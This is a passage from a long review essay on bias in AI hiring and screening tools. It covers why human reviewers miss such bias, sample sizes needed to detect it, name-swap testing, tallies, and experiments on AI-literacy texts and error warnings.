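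Bias also depends on the amount of context, as Karvonen and Marks's prompts show, and on the model version, as Gao and colleagues' 14 models show. An audit result therefore applies to one model with one prompt and one type of question. A vendor who says that a tool "passed a bias audit" should be able to say whether the audit used the customer's set-up.

### What "unfamiliar" should mean in a course

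A course that taught recruiters to expect GPT-3.5's bias would have prepared them for a model that favoured White men, but many later models leaned slightly the other way. Teaching them that "AI now favours women and Black candidates" would be no better, because the newest models in these audits often favour no group and a new prompt can change the result. An unfamiliar bias is therefore best defined as one in a direction that the reviewer would not think to look for.

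By this definition, which biases are unfamiliar depends on the person. A recruiter in Mumbai may think of caste immediately, while one in Chicago may never have considered it. Someone who has read about Amazon's hiring tool may look for bias against women in shortlisting, but fail to notice when a system shortlists many women and recommends lower salaries for them.

A familiar stereotype can also escape notice because it seems true. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 make everyday decisions as characters of different races, genders and political views. They then asked 500 Americans which differences in those decisions most needed investigation. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look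 overly fearful, but another thought it was realistic. The study used simulated characters rather than job applicants, but a recruiter who already believes that men make better engineers could similarly mistake a biased shortlist of men for good judgement.

Courses should therefore include biases in both directions, and some that match no stereotype. An unfamiliar bias is one that people are likely to miss, and it may be more or less harmful than a familiar one.

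### Could bias against the stereotype do good?

Some people would disagree with that last point, because employers still discriminate against Black applicants and an AI that favours them might make up for some of it. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants with White names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black names. If all those companies used a model with a one-percentage-point preference for Black names, that preference could in principle offset more than half of the gap.

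Wilson and Caliskan cite Drage and Mackereth (2022), who argue more generally that fixing unfair AI screening means taking account of unequal power between groups. Treating everyone the same could then preserve the advantages some people already have.

Equal-treatment law starts from the individual decision. In the United States, as Wilson and Caliskan note, employers may not base hiring decisions on race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. The rule applies whichever race or sex is disadvantaged. Gao and colleagues apply the same principle to AI and conclude that a screening tool that systematically favours one group over another fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

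Individual candidates have a similar claim. Suppose a White applicant and a Black applicant are equally qualified for an engineering job, and the AI recommends only the Black applicant because of race. The White applicant loses an interview for a reason unrelated to the job. Other employers may have treated Black engineers unfairly, but the White applicant didn't cause that and may not have gained from it. The AI's recommendation also doesn't restore the interviews that those engineers lost.

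The argument about offsetting disadvantage also applies to only some stereotype-incongruent bias. For low-status jobs, such bias favours White candidates and takes interviews away from everyone else. A model that appears to help disadvantaged groups may also leave out people who need help. In An and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 gave higher scores to women of both races but lower scores to Black men.

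Employers may still be right to try to correct a disadvantage, and discrimination that the same people meet at one employer after another probably does more damage than a single unfair rejection. A company that wants to correct it can adopt a policy openly, decide whom it should help, check that it is lawful and answer for the results. When a model favours a group by accident, nobody has taken these steps, and the preference may disappear if someone asks the model to explain its reasoning before making a recommendation.

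## Why reviewers miss bias and how they can be taught to find it

An employer can correct an AI's accidental preference for one group only if somebody notices it. Reviewers often miss it, partly because their expectations affect which decisions look suspicious to them, and partly because the few cases they see may contain too little evidence for anyone to find a pattern.

### An experiment with German and Turkish applicants

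Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, tested whether people would notice a biased hiring algorithm. They asked 260 German-speaking adults, most with no experience of human resources work, to help choose a manager and a software developer. For each job, participants saw eight men's photographs, names, ages, degrees and previous positions. Each man also had a score out of 100, supposedly from an algorithm. Five appeared to be German, two appeared to have a Turkish background and one had neither. Participants could change any score with a slider. They then saw two finalists and said whether they were satisfied with the selection.

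Each Turkish applicant was paired with an equally qualified German applicant. Half the participants saw nearly identical scores within each pair. The others saw scores that were 10% lower for the Turkish applicants, none of whom became finalists.

At the end, the researchers asked whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants and, separately, whether it had favoured Turkish ones. Of the 130 people who had seen biased scores, 54 said it had favoured Germans, so nearly 60% did not report the bias even when asked about it directly.

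Among the 130 people who had seen fair scores, 15 also reported a bias towards Germans. The two rates (42% and 12%) give a d′ of about 1 for telling a biased algorithm from a fair one, so participants did better than chance. The criterion was about 0.7, meaning they tended to report a bias only when the evidence seemed strong.

The participants had little evidence of bias. Each saw only four pairs that contained a German and a Turkish applicant, and nobody told them who was paired with whom. Someone who found all four pairs would have seen the Turkish applicant score lower every time, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The finalists were even weaker evidence, because picking two of the eight applicants at random would leave out both Turkish men 54% of the time.

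### Which came first, noticing or overriding?

According to the paper's abstract, relying less on the algorithm led people to notice the bias. Wilson and colleagues cite the same study as showing the reverse, that people rely less on recommendations once they notice a bias. A course should make people rework the scores themselves if overriding the algorithm leads them to notice bias, but it should teach them to recognise bias if noticing it leads them to override.

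The results can't settle this, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias and asked about it only after both rounds. Random assignment does show that biased scores changed people's behaviour a little, since people who saw them adjusted the scores more and were more often dissatisfied with the finalists.

Among people who saw biased scores, those who changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias, but those dissatisfied with the finalists were. They may have noticed the bias first and rejected the finalists because of it, or disliked the finalists for another reason and suspected bias only when asked about it. When dissatisfied participants said what should count for more, they chose qualifications more often than diversity.

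The researchers had also chosen the finalists in advance, regardless of the scores participants gave. A participant who raised a Turkish applicant's score and then saw him left out of the finalists would have had a new reason to suspect the algorithm.

Two further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. In one, researchers would tell a random half of participants about the bias and measure whether they changed more scores than the other half. In the other, they would have a random half score every applicant themselves and then ask everyone about bias.

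Changing scores was not linked to noticing bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that people may have seen that some scores did not fit the qualifications without recognising that one group was being scored unfairly low. A recruiter who corrects a score in this way may help that applicant, but she won't report the tool, and it will go on underrating other Turkish applicants.

### When advice fits a stereotype

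Selective adherence means being more likely to follow advice when it fits a stereotype than when it doesn't. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach take the idea from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), whose participants saw predictions about teachers' performance. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. They were about as selective with a human expert's prediction as with an algorithm's, so the problem is not unique to AI.

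The German experiment gives this idea only weak support. The researchers correlated three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with how much participants changed the scores for each job. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. Participants with warmer feelings towards Turkish people changed the scores more for the manager job.

They also report that people with more negative feelings noticed the bias less often. However, that analysis included participants who had seen fair scores, for whom "no bias" was the right answer. The model classified 73.5% of answers correctly, the same as it would have by predicting that nobody reported a bias. The data therefore don't show that prejudice stopped people from noticing.

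Evidence from real decisions is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing. Race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's advice, and Black people received longer sentences. The review suggests that the judges' own bias may explain this.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports that, in a child protection experiment, people working with an algorithm to choose which cases to investigate produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than the algorithm would have produced alone. The figures for the algorithm alone are estimates, but the result is a good reason not to assume that human discretion always adds bias.

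Selective adherence can't explain the résumé-screening experiment either. Bias that contradicted the stereotype influenced people at least as much as bias that matched it, and people who called the advice unimportant mostly resisted only the familiar, stereotypical bias.

### Expectations about who suffers discrimination

People have stereotypes about groups, but they also have expectations about which groups face discrimination. A reviewer may reject the idea that men deserve higher pay and also know that employers have often underpaid women. She would then closely examine a decision that disadvantages a woman, and perhaps look less closely at one that disadvantages a man.

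Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, studied this without AI, using pay decisions by a fictional panel of supervisors. Participants first worked out the panel's rule that employees deserved a rise if their three performance scores averaged more than 3.5. They practised until they could predict 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions. The researchers then told them about complaints of bias and asked them to flag suspicious decisions among 256 new cases, each with a name and portrait.

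In the first study, 247 people flagged roughly 75% of unfair decisions and 16% of fair ones (estimated from the average d′ and criterion). They were more likely to flag refusals than pay rises, whether or not the decision was fair. They were also somewhat more likely to suspect bias when a woman was refused a rise or a man received one.

The second study involved 487 people. For about half of them, the panel refused rises to half the deserving women and gave rises to half the undeserving men. For the rest, the researchers swapped the sexes. Participants could tell unfair decisions from fair ones about equally well in both versions, but their impressions of the overall pattern differed. The table shows how often they thought the panel had refused rises to deserving employees, from 0 (never) to 6 (always). The last row comes from a later study in which unfair decisions were equally common for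 women and men.

| Actual bias | Deserving women refused | Deserving men refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against women | 3.54 | 2.31 | 1.23 more for women |
| Against men | 2.71 | 3.14 | 0.43 more for men |
| None | 3.29 | 2.94 | 0.35 more for women |

Participants judged the bias against men to be about a third as large as an identical bias against women. When there was no bias, they still thought women had fared worse. Their ratings reversed when the bias did, so they had learned something from the decisions, but their expectations seem to have pulled every rating in the same direction.

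This is the clearest evidence here that people underestimate unfamiliar bias. The participants were White adults aged 18 to 49 judging a human panel, so the size of the effect may differ for recruiters using AI. But they also had an explicit standard and hundreds of cases, which recruiters usually lack.

People in the group that the panel disadvantaged were no better at recognising unfair decisions. Men did slightly better than women, whichever sex the panel favoured. Jakob and colleagues suspect that this reflects who volunteered and stayed, because 39.5% of women abandoned the first study, compared with 23.8% of men. Still, employers can't assume that a diverse review team will find bias without training.

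The researchers point out that the right training depends on the reviewer's problem. People who can't tell unfair decisions from fair ones need practice in recognising them. People who suspect bias too readily or not readily enough need more accurate beliefs about how common it is. For a particular AI tool, those beliefs should come from the tool's record, because its bias may not resemble society's.

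### How many cases it takes

In the pay experiment, a single decision could break the rule, but when an AI chooses between equally qualified applicants, reviewers can detect a bias only from a pattern across many choices.

Suppose an AI picks one of two equally qualified applicants for each vacancy, one from group A and one from group B. A reviewer wants to know whether it favours group A. She accepts a 5% risk of accusing a fair system and wants an 80% chance of catching a biased one. The number of vacancies she needs, *n*, follows from four steps:

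1. A fair system picks group A in about half the vacancies. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √n ÷ 2.
2. The reviewer needs a threshold that a fair system would pass only 5% of the time. On a bell curve, this is 1.645 standard deviations above the average, or n/2 + 1.645 × √n/2.
3. A biased system picks group A with some higher probability, *p*. Its average is pn and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)n). To pass the threshold 80% of the time, its average must be 0.84 standard deviations above it.
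4. Putting these together gives √n = [0.822 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))] ÷ (p − 0.5).

If the AI picks group A 75% of the time, the top of the formula is 0.822 + 0.364, or about 1.187. Dividing by 0.25 gives 4.75, and squaring that gives 22.5, so the reviewer needs 23 vacancies. She should suspect bias if the AI picks group A for at least 16 of them.

In the résumé-screening experiment, the AI with the mildest bias picked group A 61% of the time. The same calculation gives 126 vacancies for that AI. Each participant in the experiment saw one moderately biased screen.

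The reviewer also has to decide whether to look for bias in one direction or both. If she checks only whether the AI favours men, no amount of bias towards women will pass her threshold. Checking both directions means splitting the 5% risk between them, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and requires more cases:

| Share of picks going to one group | Vacancies needed to check one direction | Vacancies needed to check both |
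|---|---|---|
| 75% | 23 | 29 |
| 61% | 126 | 160 |
| 55% | 617 | 783 |

A recruiter who fills five vacancies a month would need about six months to detect the 75% bias in either direction, and more than two and a half years to detect the 61% bias. Twenty recruiters using the same tool could pool records of 160 vacancies in under two months. The employer therefore shares the job of finding a moderate bias with individual reviewers, and has to collect the records.

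These are minimum figures. They assume that the picks are independent, so running the same two résumés through the tool 23 times would not be enough. They also assume equal qualifications, which are rare outside an experiment. A fair tool will still fail the test one time in twenty. It will fail more often if the reviewer recalculates after every vacancy and stops as soon as the result looks suspicious, so she should choose the number of cases in advance.

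### Judging first and swapping names

A recruiter can see how the AI influences her by writing down her own choices before she opens its recommendations. Suppose she does this for 40 vacancies and changes her mind 12 times after seeing the advice. If 11 of those changes favour men, she has found a pattern she would probably have missed if she had relied on memory.

Judging first has limits. If the recruiter and the AI share a bias, they will agree and nothing will look wrong. If she started with a preference for women, even a fair AI would move her towards men. She can tell from her notes that the advice changed her choices in one direction, but not whether the bias was hers or the AI's.

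A reviewer can test the AI directly, as researchers do in audits, by running a résumé through the tool twice and changing only the name or another sign of group membership between runs.

Testing each résumé twice, with only the name changed, takes far fewer résumés than comparing separate groups of applicants. If a tool recommends about half of all applicants but favours one group by one percentage point, detecting that gap by comparing two separate groups of equally qualified applicants would take about 31,000 people in each. If swapping the name changes the recommendation on 5% of résumés, 3% in favour of one group and 2% in favour of the other, about 3,100 résumés would be enough. That is still too many for a recruiter to test by hand, but an employer or vendor could automate the test.

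One swap on one résumé proves little. Roy and colleagues' audit of Indian surnames showed that the result can depend on the particular pair. A reviewer should test several names from each group on many résumés, using the employer's own prompt and settings.

Swapping names can also miss a bias that works through proxies such as colleges or wording, because these stay the same in both versions. Testers can swap the proxies too, but only the ones they think of.

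A reviewer who can't rerun the tool could still ask herself whether the recommendation would surprise her if the names were reversed. This takes almost no effort and might prompt a second look. But it is a much weaker check than rerunning the tool, because she would be imagining the answer with the same expectations that may have hidden the bias.

### Keeping a tally

A tally records how many qualified applicants from each group the AI recommended and how many the reviewer chose. The second count matters because a reviewer may reduce the tool's bias, pass it on or add her own.

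How figures are presented affects what people notice. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (1994) reports an experiment in which people saw the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of an invented company. They easily spotted discrimination when the better-qualified sex in a department earned less, but found it harder to spot when the underpaid sex was not better qualified. They also judged discrimination as more unfair when it disadvantaged women, much as Jakob and colleagues' participants were more inclined to suspect it in such cases.

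For an AI tool, this is a reason to put the groups' selection rates side by side for each job. A single total can even point the wrong way, as in this invented example:

| Job | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 80 of 100 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Administrator | 20 of 40 (50%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |
| Both jobs | 100 of 140 (71%) | 89 of 140 (64%) |

The AI recommended women at a higher rate for both jobs, but the total suggests that it favoured men. This is because most women applied for the administrator job, for which the AI recommended a smaller share of applicants of either sex. Someone who expected bias against women might take the bottom row as confirmation and look no further.

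Names are also an unreliable way to assign people to groups, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. Information that applicants have given about themselves is better, and it should be kept apart from the files that recruiters read. The person who keeps the tally should then ask whether the tool favours either group, because someone who asks only "does it discriminate against women?" may not check whether it discriminates against men.

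### Explanations can move the errors around

Reviewers might expect to find bias faster by reading an explanation of the AI's reasoning than by counting cases. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested a common kind of explanation, which highlights the words that most influenced the AI. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher.

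The AI was right about eight of the 14. Its six mistakes all followed the gender stereotype, with three female professors classified as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Three groups of participants saw the same recommendations. The first group saw no explanation, the second saw relevant words highlighted, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband", "wife" and pronouns.

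Highlighting either relevant or gendered words didn't make participants more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with relevant words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and these differences could easily be chance. But the highlights changed whom participants got wrong. Without them, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap, to 9.7 percentage points, while highlighting relevant words widened it.

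People who saw gendered words overrode more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They classified more women as professors and more men as teachers, but were no better at recognising the AI's mistakes. The gap narrowed because their reaction happened to counter the AI's bias. Schoeffer and colleagues did not include errors in the other direction, where the same reaction would have widened the gap.

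Participants also rated the AI's fairness at 3.5 out of 5 when its explanations highlighted relevant words and 2.5 when they highlighted gendered ones, although it gave the same biased advice in both cases. Those who saw relevant words were also less likely to correct the AI when it wrongly called a man a professor. A vendor could therefore make a biased tool look fair by highlighting only relevant words. A reviewer who sees a gendered word in an explanation has a reason to test the tool, but she can conclude very little if she doesn't see one.

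### Awareness training and the implicit association test

Many employers try to reduce bias by making staff aware of their own. Their unconscious-bias training often includes an implicit association test (IAT), according to Wilson and colleagues, who used one in the résumé-screening experiment. Some participants took the test, which involved sorting words and pictures related to race and status for about five minutes, before they chose candidates, and the others took it afterwards.

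People who took the test first made less stereotyped choices. For high-status jobs, they favoured Black candidates over White ones about 13 percentage points more often than people who took it later. The difference was almost the same for Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the difference appeared in low-status jobs, where people who took the test first favoured them 12.6 percentage points less often.

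Wilson and colleagues conclude that such tests can make people more resilient to biased AI, but the evidence is thin. The effect of taking the test first differed reliably between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, including the one behind the 13-point figure. They also modelled whether the test changed how people responded to particular kinds of AI advice, and they report no significant effect.

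The result is therefore a possible shift away from the racial stereotype, averaged over all the advice people saw. That is different from resisting the AI. In an invented example, people who have not taken the test choose White candidates for high-status jobs 80% of the time when the AI favours White candidates, and 30% of the time when it favours Black candidates. If the test moves everyone 13 points against the stereotype, those figures become 67% and 17%. Choices made with the first AI are then closer to an even split, but choices made with the second are further from it, because the test and the AI both shift choices towards Black candidates.

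It isn't clear why the test would have this effect, since participants' scores only weakly predicted their choices. Sorting faces and status words may have suggested to participants that the study was about race, so they may have chosen more carefully or tried to appear unprejudiced. An effect like that could fade by the time a recruiter next reviews résumés.

Fuller awareness training could do more than a five-minute test. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that knowing more about discrimination and algorithmic bias may weaken selective adherence. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach think exercises like their experiment could help. They report that people they interviewed after a similar task had begun to reflect on it.

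But training that describes only familiar discrimination could make unfamiliar bias harder to find. Participants in the pay experiment already tended to see bias against women where there was none and to underestimate bias against men. A course that reinforced this tendency might help them catch more decisions biased against women, but also lead to more false alarms and leave bias against men unnoticed.

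An employer can test whether training helps recruiters resist biased AI by giving trained and untrained recruiters the same matched résumés with AI recommendations, some biased towards each group and some fair. If the training works, the trained recruiters' choices should be closer to an even split than the untrained recruiters' under both kinds of bias. If the trained recruiters instead favour the same group more often whatever the AI recommends, the course has changed their preferences without teaching them to detect bias.

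## Teaching with explanations and warnings

The cheapest way to teach people about AI advice is to give them something to read, such as a page on how the system works, a line about its error rate or a reminder that they are responsible for the decision. Any of these could make people more suspicious of the advice without making them better at judging it.

### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

Researchers had some reason to expect that a text would help. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation as those who said they were "extremely familiar". That is only a correlation, though, and the recommended treatment may also be the right one.

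*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a text about ChatGPT on Estonian students in their last year of school. Ten of the 72 invited schools took part, and the analysis included 36 students. Nineteen read the full text, which took 4.3 minutes on average. It covered the chatbot's strengths, how it predicts the next word, how to write a good prompt and where it goes wrong, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only the general introduction, which took about a minute.

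All the students then tried eight logic and mathematics puzzles written for pupils four or five years younger. A screenshot below each puzzle showed ChatGPT's worked answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students could use that answer or pick from four other options.

Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% for the others, a statistically significant difference (p = .025).

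These averages give a d′, a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, of about 0.37 for students who read the full text and 0.73 for the others. The criterion c was about −0.15 and −0.51 respectively, so the students who read the full text were also less ready to accept answers in general. These figures are rough because they treat each group as one person.

If the same acceptance rates held for other tools, reading the text would make students respond appropriately more often only when the tool was right less than about 29% of the time. With a tool that was right 80% of the time, students who had read the text would respond appropriately to about 61% of its answers, compared with about 74% for students who hadn't.

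### How little 36 students can show

All these figures are very uncertain. Given how much the students varied, the text's true effect on over-reliance could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The rise in under-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 33 points.

Puppart and Aru suggest that even a larger study would probably not find a large effect on over-reliance. But their data don't rule out a fall of 27 points, which would cut over-reliance roughly in half. They also doubt that the text simply made students averse to ChatGPT, because aversion should have reduced over-reliance as well. But if d′ had stayed the same and students had only become more cautious, over-reliance would have fallen by about 21 points, which the data don't rule out either. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the text made students worse at judging the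 answers or only warier of them.

The groups may not have been fully comparable either. Puppart and Aru removed five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text. The control group had not received that text, so this rule could not remove any careless readers from it.

### Why the text might not have helped

The students may not have been able to check ChatGPT's answers. When they rejected a wrong one, they chose the right answer only 22 times out of 69 (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. A student who can't solve a puzzle will also struggle to find the mistake in someone else's solution, however much she knows about language models.

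Most of the tips in the text were also of little use in this task. Students read that they should ask ChatGPT a question several times in different words, ask for its reasoning and check facts elsewhere, but in the experiment they had a fixed screenshot and a puzzle with no facts to look up.

The text didn't make students decide more slowly, and both groups spent about 1.6 minutes deciding whether to use each answer. Across both groups, students who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru see as a sign that fast thinking contributes to over-reliance. But students who took longer over right answers also rejected more of those. Slower students seem to have been more inclined to reject any answer, so telling people to slow down might have the same drawback as the text.

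After reading, students in the full-text group felt better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They did not feel clearly better informed about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew it makes mistakes.

### Short texts with better results

Other short texts have done better. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) deals with AI systems given cases unlike those they were trained on. According to Puppart and Aru, a short text warning people that the AI performs worse on such cases significantly reduced over-reliance.

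Such a text gives people something to look for. A loan officer who knows that her tool was trained on data about salaried city workers can notice that an applicant who owns a fishing boat is different from them. If she knows only that AI sometimes makes things up, she cannot tell from the file whether it has done so this time.

Puppart and Aru also describe a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is harder to reconcile with the Estonian result, because the two texts took about the same time to read. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments often used simulated AI systems, and people may trust those differently from a chatbot they already know. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found that reminders to verify language models' answers reduced both kinds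 of error. The Estonian experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit.

An Australian trial, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, taught people which questions to ask an AI. The researchers analysed answers from 592 adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. Some watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw a set of images and the rest saw neither. They then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, including "higher risk" ones that would normally need a clinician's interpretation.

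On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask the higher-risk questions averaged 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. People who had seen the animation or the images trusted ChatGPT's answers less, but their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change. One would hope for this selective caution, but the Estonian students didn't show it.

However, the trial measured only what people said they would do. Someone with a worrying test result late at night may still ask ChatGPT. Deciding whether to consult an AI is also a different skill from judging advice it has already given.

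### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested single-sentence messages in a simulated medical task. Participants judged from images of tissue with dark and light cells whether each patient had an invented disease. Some participants were told that more dark cells than light meant the patient was ill, and the others were given the reverse rule. Everyone practised before starting.

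An AI then labelled 60 images as positive or negative. It mislabelled ten of them, all with a 60/40 split between the two colours. Participants then judged 25 more images without the AI.

In the first experiment, 175 Spanish university students worked with this AI. Those who read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong followed 13% of the wrong ones. Those who read that 80% were correct followed 20% of the wrong ones, and those who read nothing about its accuracy followed 29%.

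Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but their data don't establish this. The "20% wrong" group did clearly better than the group with no information, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The "80% correct" group did not differ reliably from either other group. Earlier studies they cite also had conflicting results. Lacson and colleagues found that the wording affected how people used an automated aid, while Kim and Song found that any statement about performance made people less likely to accept an AI's suggestions, however it was phrased.

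Participants' estimates of the AI's error rate make it less likely that the messages worked by giving people a more accurate picture of the AI. At the end, the "20% wrong" group estimated the error rate at 27% on average, and the "80% correct" group estimated 35%. The group with no information came closest to the true rate of 17%, estimating 22%. Yet it had followed the most wrong advice, so knowing roughly how often an AI fails is evidently not enough to catch its failures.

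### One warning, two results

The second and third experiments tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table compares all three experiments with the Estonian one. In the tissue experiments, every group rejected correct advice only 1% to 2% of the time.

| Message | Wrong advice followed with the message | Wrong advice followed without it | Did right advice suffer? |
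|---|---|---|---|
| Four-minute text on ChatGPT | 49% | 56% | Yes, rejections rose from 19% to 37% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | No |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 29% | No |
| General warning, second experiment | 17% | 30% | No |
| General warning, third experiment | 32% | 35% | No |

The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment (198 participants) but not in the third (243 participants), which used almost the same procedure. The two results are compatible with one modest effect. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 16.

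In the third experiment, some people worked without the AI, and they misjudged only 4% of the images on which it gave the others wrong advice. People who had practised an easy rule and had read that AI makes mistakes still followed about a third of the wrong advice. For these images, switching the AI off would have prevented far more errors than the warning did.

People also tended to keep making the AI's mistake after they stopped using it. In the unassisted phase of the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning misjudged 24% of the kind of images it had got wrong, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people from acquiring the AI's bias, because the warned group did not differ reliably from the group that never used the AI. But the warned group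 did not differ reliably from the unwarned group either. The second experiment supports their claim better, since people who had read the warning misjudged about 14% of these images, compared with 28% for those who had not.

This is "bias" in the statistical sense, a consistent error about one kind of image, and it involved no social group. But a hiring tool can be biased in the same way if it is accurate about most applicants and consistently wrong about some. The error persisted, which suggests that recruiters could learn such a tool's preferences and keep them after the employer had withdrawn it.

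### Warnings for people choosing applicants

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested a warning about errors and a reminder of responsibility in a recruitment task. The 93 participants, about 90% of them students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. The dashboard opened with the AI's ratings, and participants could click through to each applicant's profile, more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, and a transcript of a conversation with a chatbot.

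The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. Two applicants who lacked an essential requirement were rated too high, and one was rated too low because the AI had not recognised the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors in the profiles but not on the opening page.

One group read how the AI had rated the applicants, that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A second group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The control group read only how the dashboard worked.

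For the first job, people who had read the error warning opened 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second job, they spent about twice as long on the chatbot transcripts as the control group. Most other measures of checking showed no clear difference, and people who had read the warning spent, if anything, less time on the main profile pages.

The extra checking didn't clearly improve their choices. On average, all three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement. People who had read the warning still rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7 in the control group.

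Which information people check may matter more than how much they check. Participants who spent more time on the profiles and detailed pages tended to choose better, but time spent on the transcripts had little relation to how well they chose. For the second job, participants put most of their extra effort after the warning into the transcripts. The instruction to check "all relevant information" didn't indicate where the errors were likely to be.

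### Feeling responsible without checking more

The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible but had no clear effect on how much they checked or whom they chose. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in all the groups may have expected the researchers to evaluate them, so the reminder added little. They also cite research in which people performed better when responsible for how they made a decision, but not when responsible for its outcome. This explanation is less convincing here because the participants expected questions about their reasoning.

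In earlier flight simulations by Skitka and colleagues, making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. An employer can also do more than an experimenter who only gives people something to read. A recruiter might check more carefully if her manager regularly goes through her decisions with her, but merely reading that she is legally responsible gives her no extra time or knowledge.

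*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) appears to analyse the same experiment, since the participants, dashboard and tasks match, so it shouldn't count as a second trial. It reports that neither message had a "moderating effect", meaning that neither changed the link between how evenly people looked through the applicants and how well they chose. This doesn't mean that neither message helped.

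Their tables suggest that the error warning was associated with somewhat better choices. Among people who opened at least one profile, those who had read the warning looked at more profile pages and scored about 5 points higher out of 100 for the quality of their selection. The reminder of responsibility showed no such benefit. The evidence for the warning is weak because the analysis leaves out the 31 of 186 selections that people made without looking at any profiles. All of those selections contained errors, and an effective warning should make such selections rarer.

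Malin and colleagues also found that people paid the most attention to the applicant the AI ranked first and relatively little to those at the bottom. A tool that rates an applicant too low because of her degree or ethnicity therefore also moves her to the part of the list where reviewers are least likely to open her profile and find the mistake.

### What to put in a warning

A general warning reduced errors in one of the tissue experiments, and none of these trials compared a general warning with one about the specific cases where the AI fails. The trials therefore don't establish that only specific warnings work.

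The ability to check the advice is a better-supported explanation. People in the tissue experiments could judge nearly every image correctly on their own, so a warning that made them look again could lead them to the right answer. The Estonian students, by contrast, usually got the puzzle wrong even after rejecting ChatGPT's wrong answer. But being able to check is not enough, since many people in the third tissue experiment followed advice they could have seen was wrong.

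How successful a text appears also depends on which outcome is measured. The Australian trial changed people's intentions, and Kupfer and colleagues' warning increased some kinds of checking and raised people's opinion of their own decisions. Neither result shows that people made better decisions.

A more useful warning for Kupfer and colleagues' dashboard might have been "This tool sometimes misses academic titles, so check the education of applicants with low ratings." A recruiter could act on that within seconds, and it would direct her to the applicants who are otherwise neglected. Someone first has to find the weakness by testing the tool on cases with known answers. They also have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, or recruiters may keep looking for an error that no longer occurs.

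Warnings about group bias can also put people off a fair tool, and they may not stop people from following a biased one. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues, in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed the biased AI as often as the fair one despite a warning about discrimination.

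Naming the group and the job might work better. A recruiter could read that, in the latest test, the tool recommended men for technician jobs ten percentage points more often than equally qualified women. She would then know which applicants to look at again. A trial would have to check that she didn't also start "correcting" fair recommendations.

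## Teaching with practice, workshops and longer courses

A recruiter who has read that an AI tool makes mistakes still has to recognise one when she sees it. She can practise on cases whose answers somebody has already settled:

1. She reads the case and predicts whether the AI will get it right.
2. She looks at the AI's recommendation.
3. She decides whether to accept it.
4. She learns the right answer.
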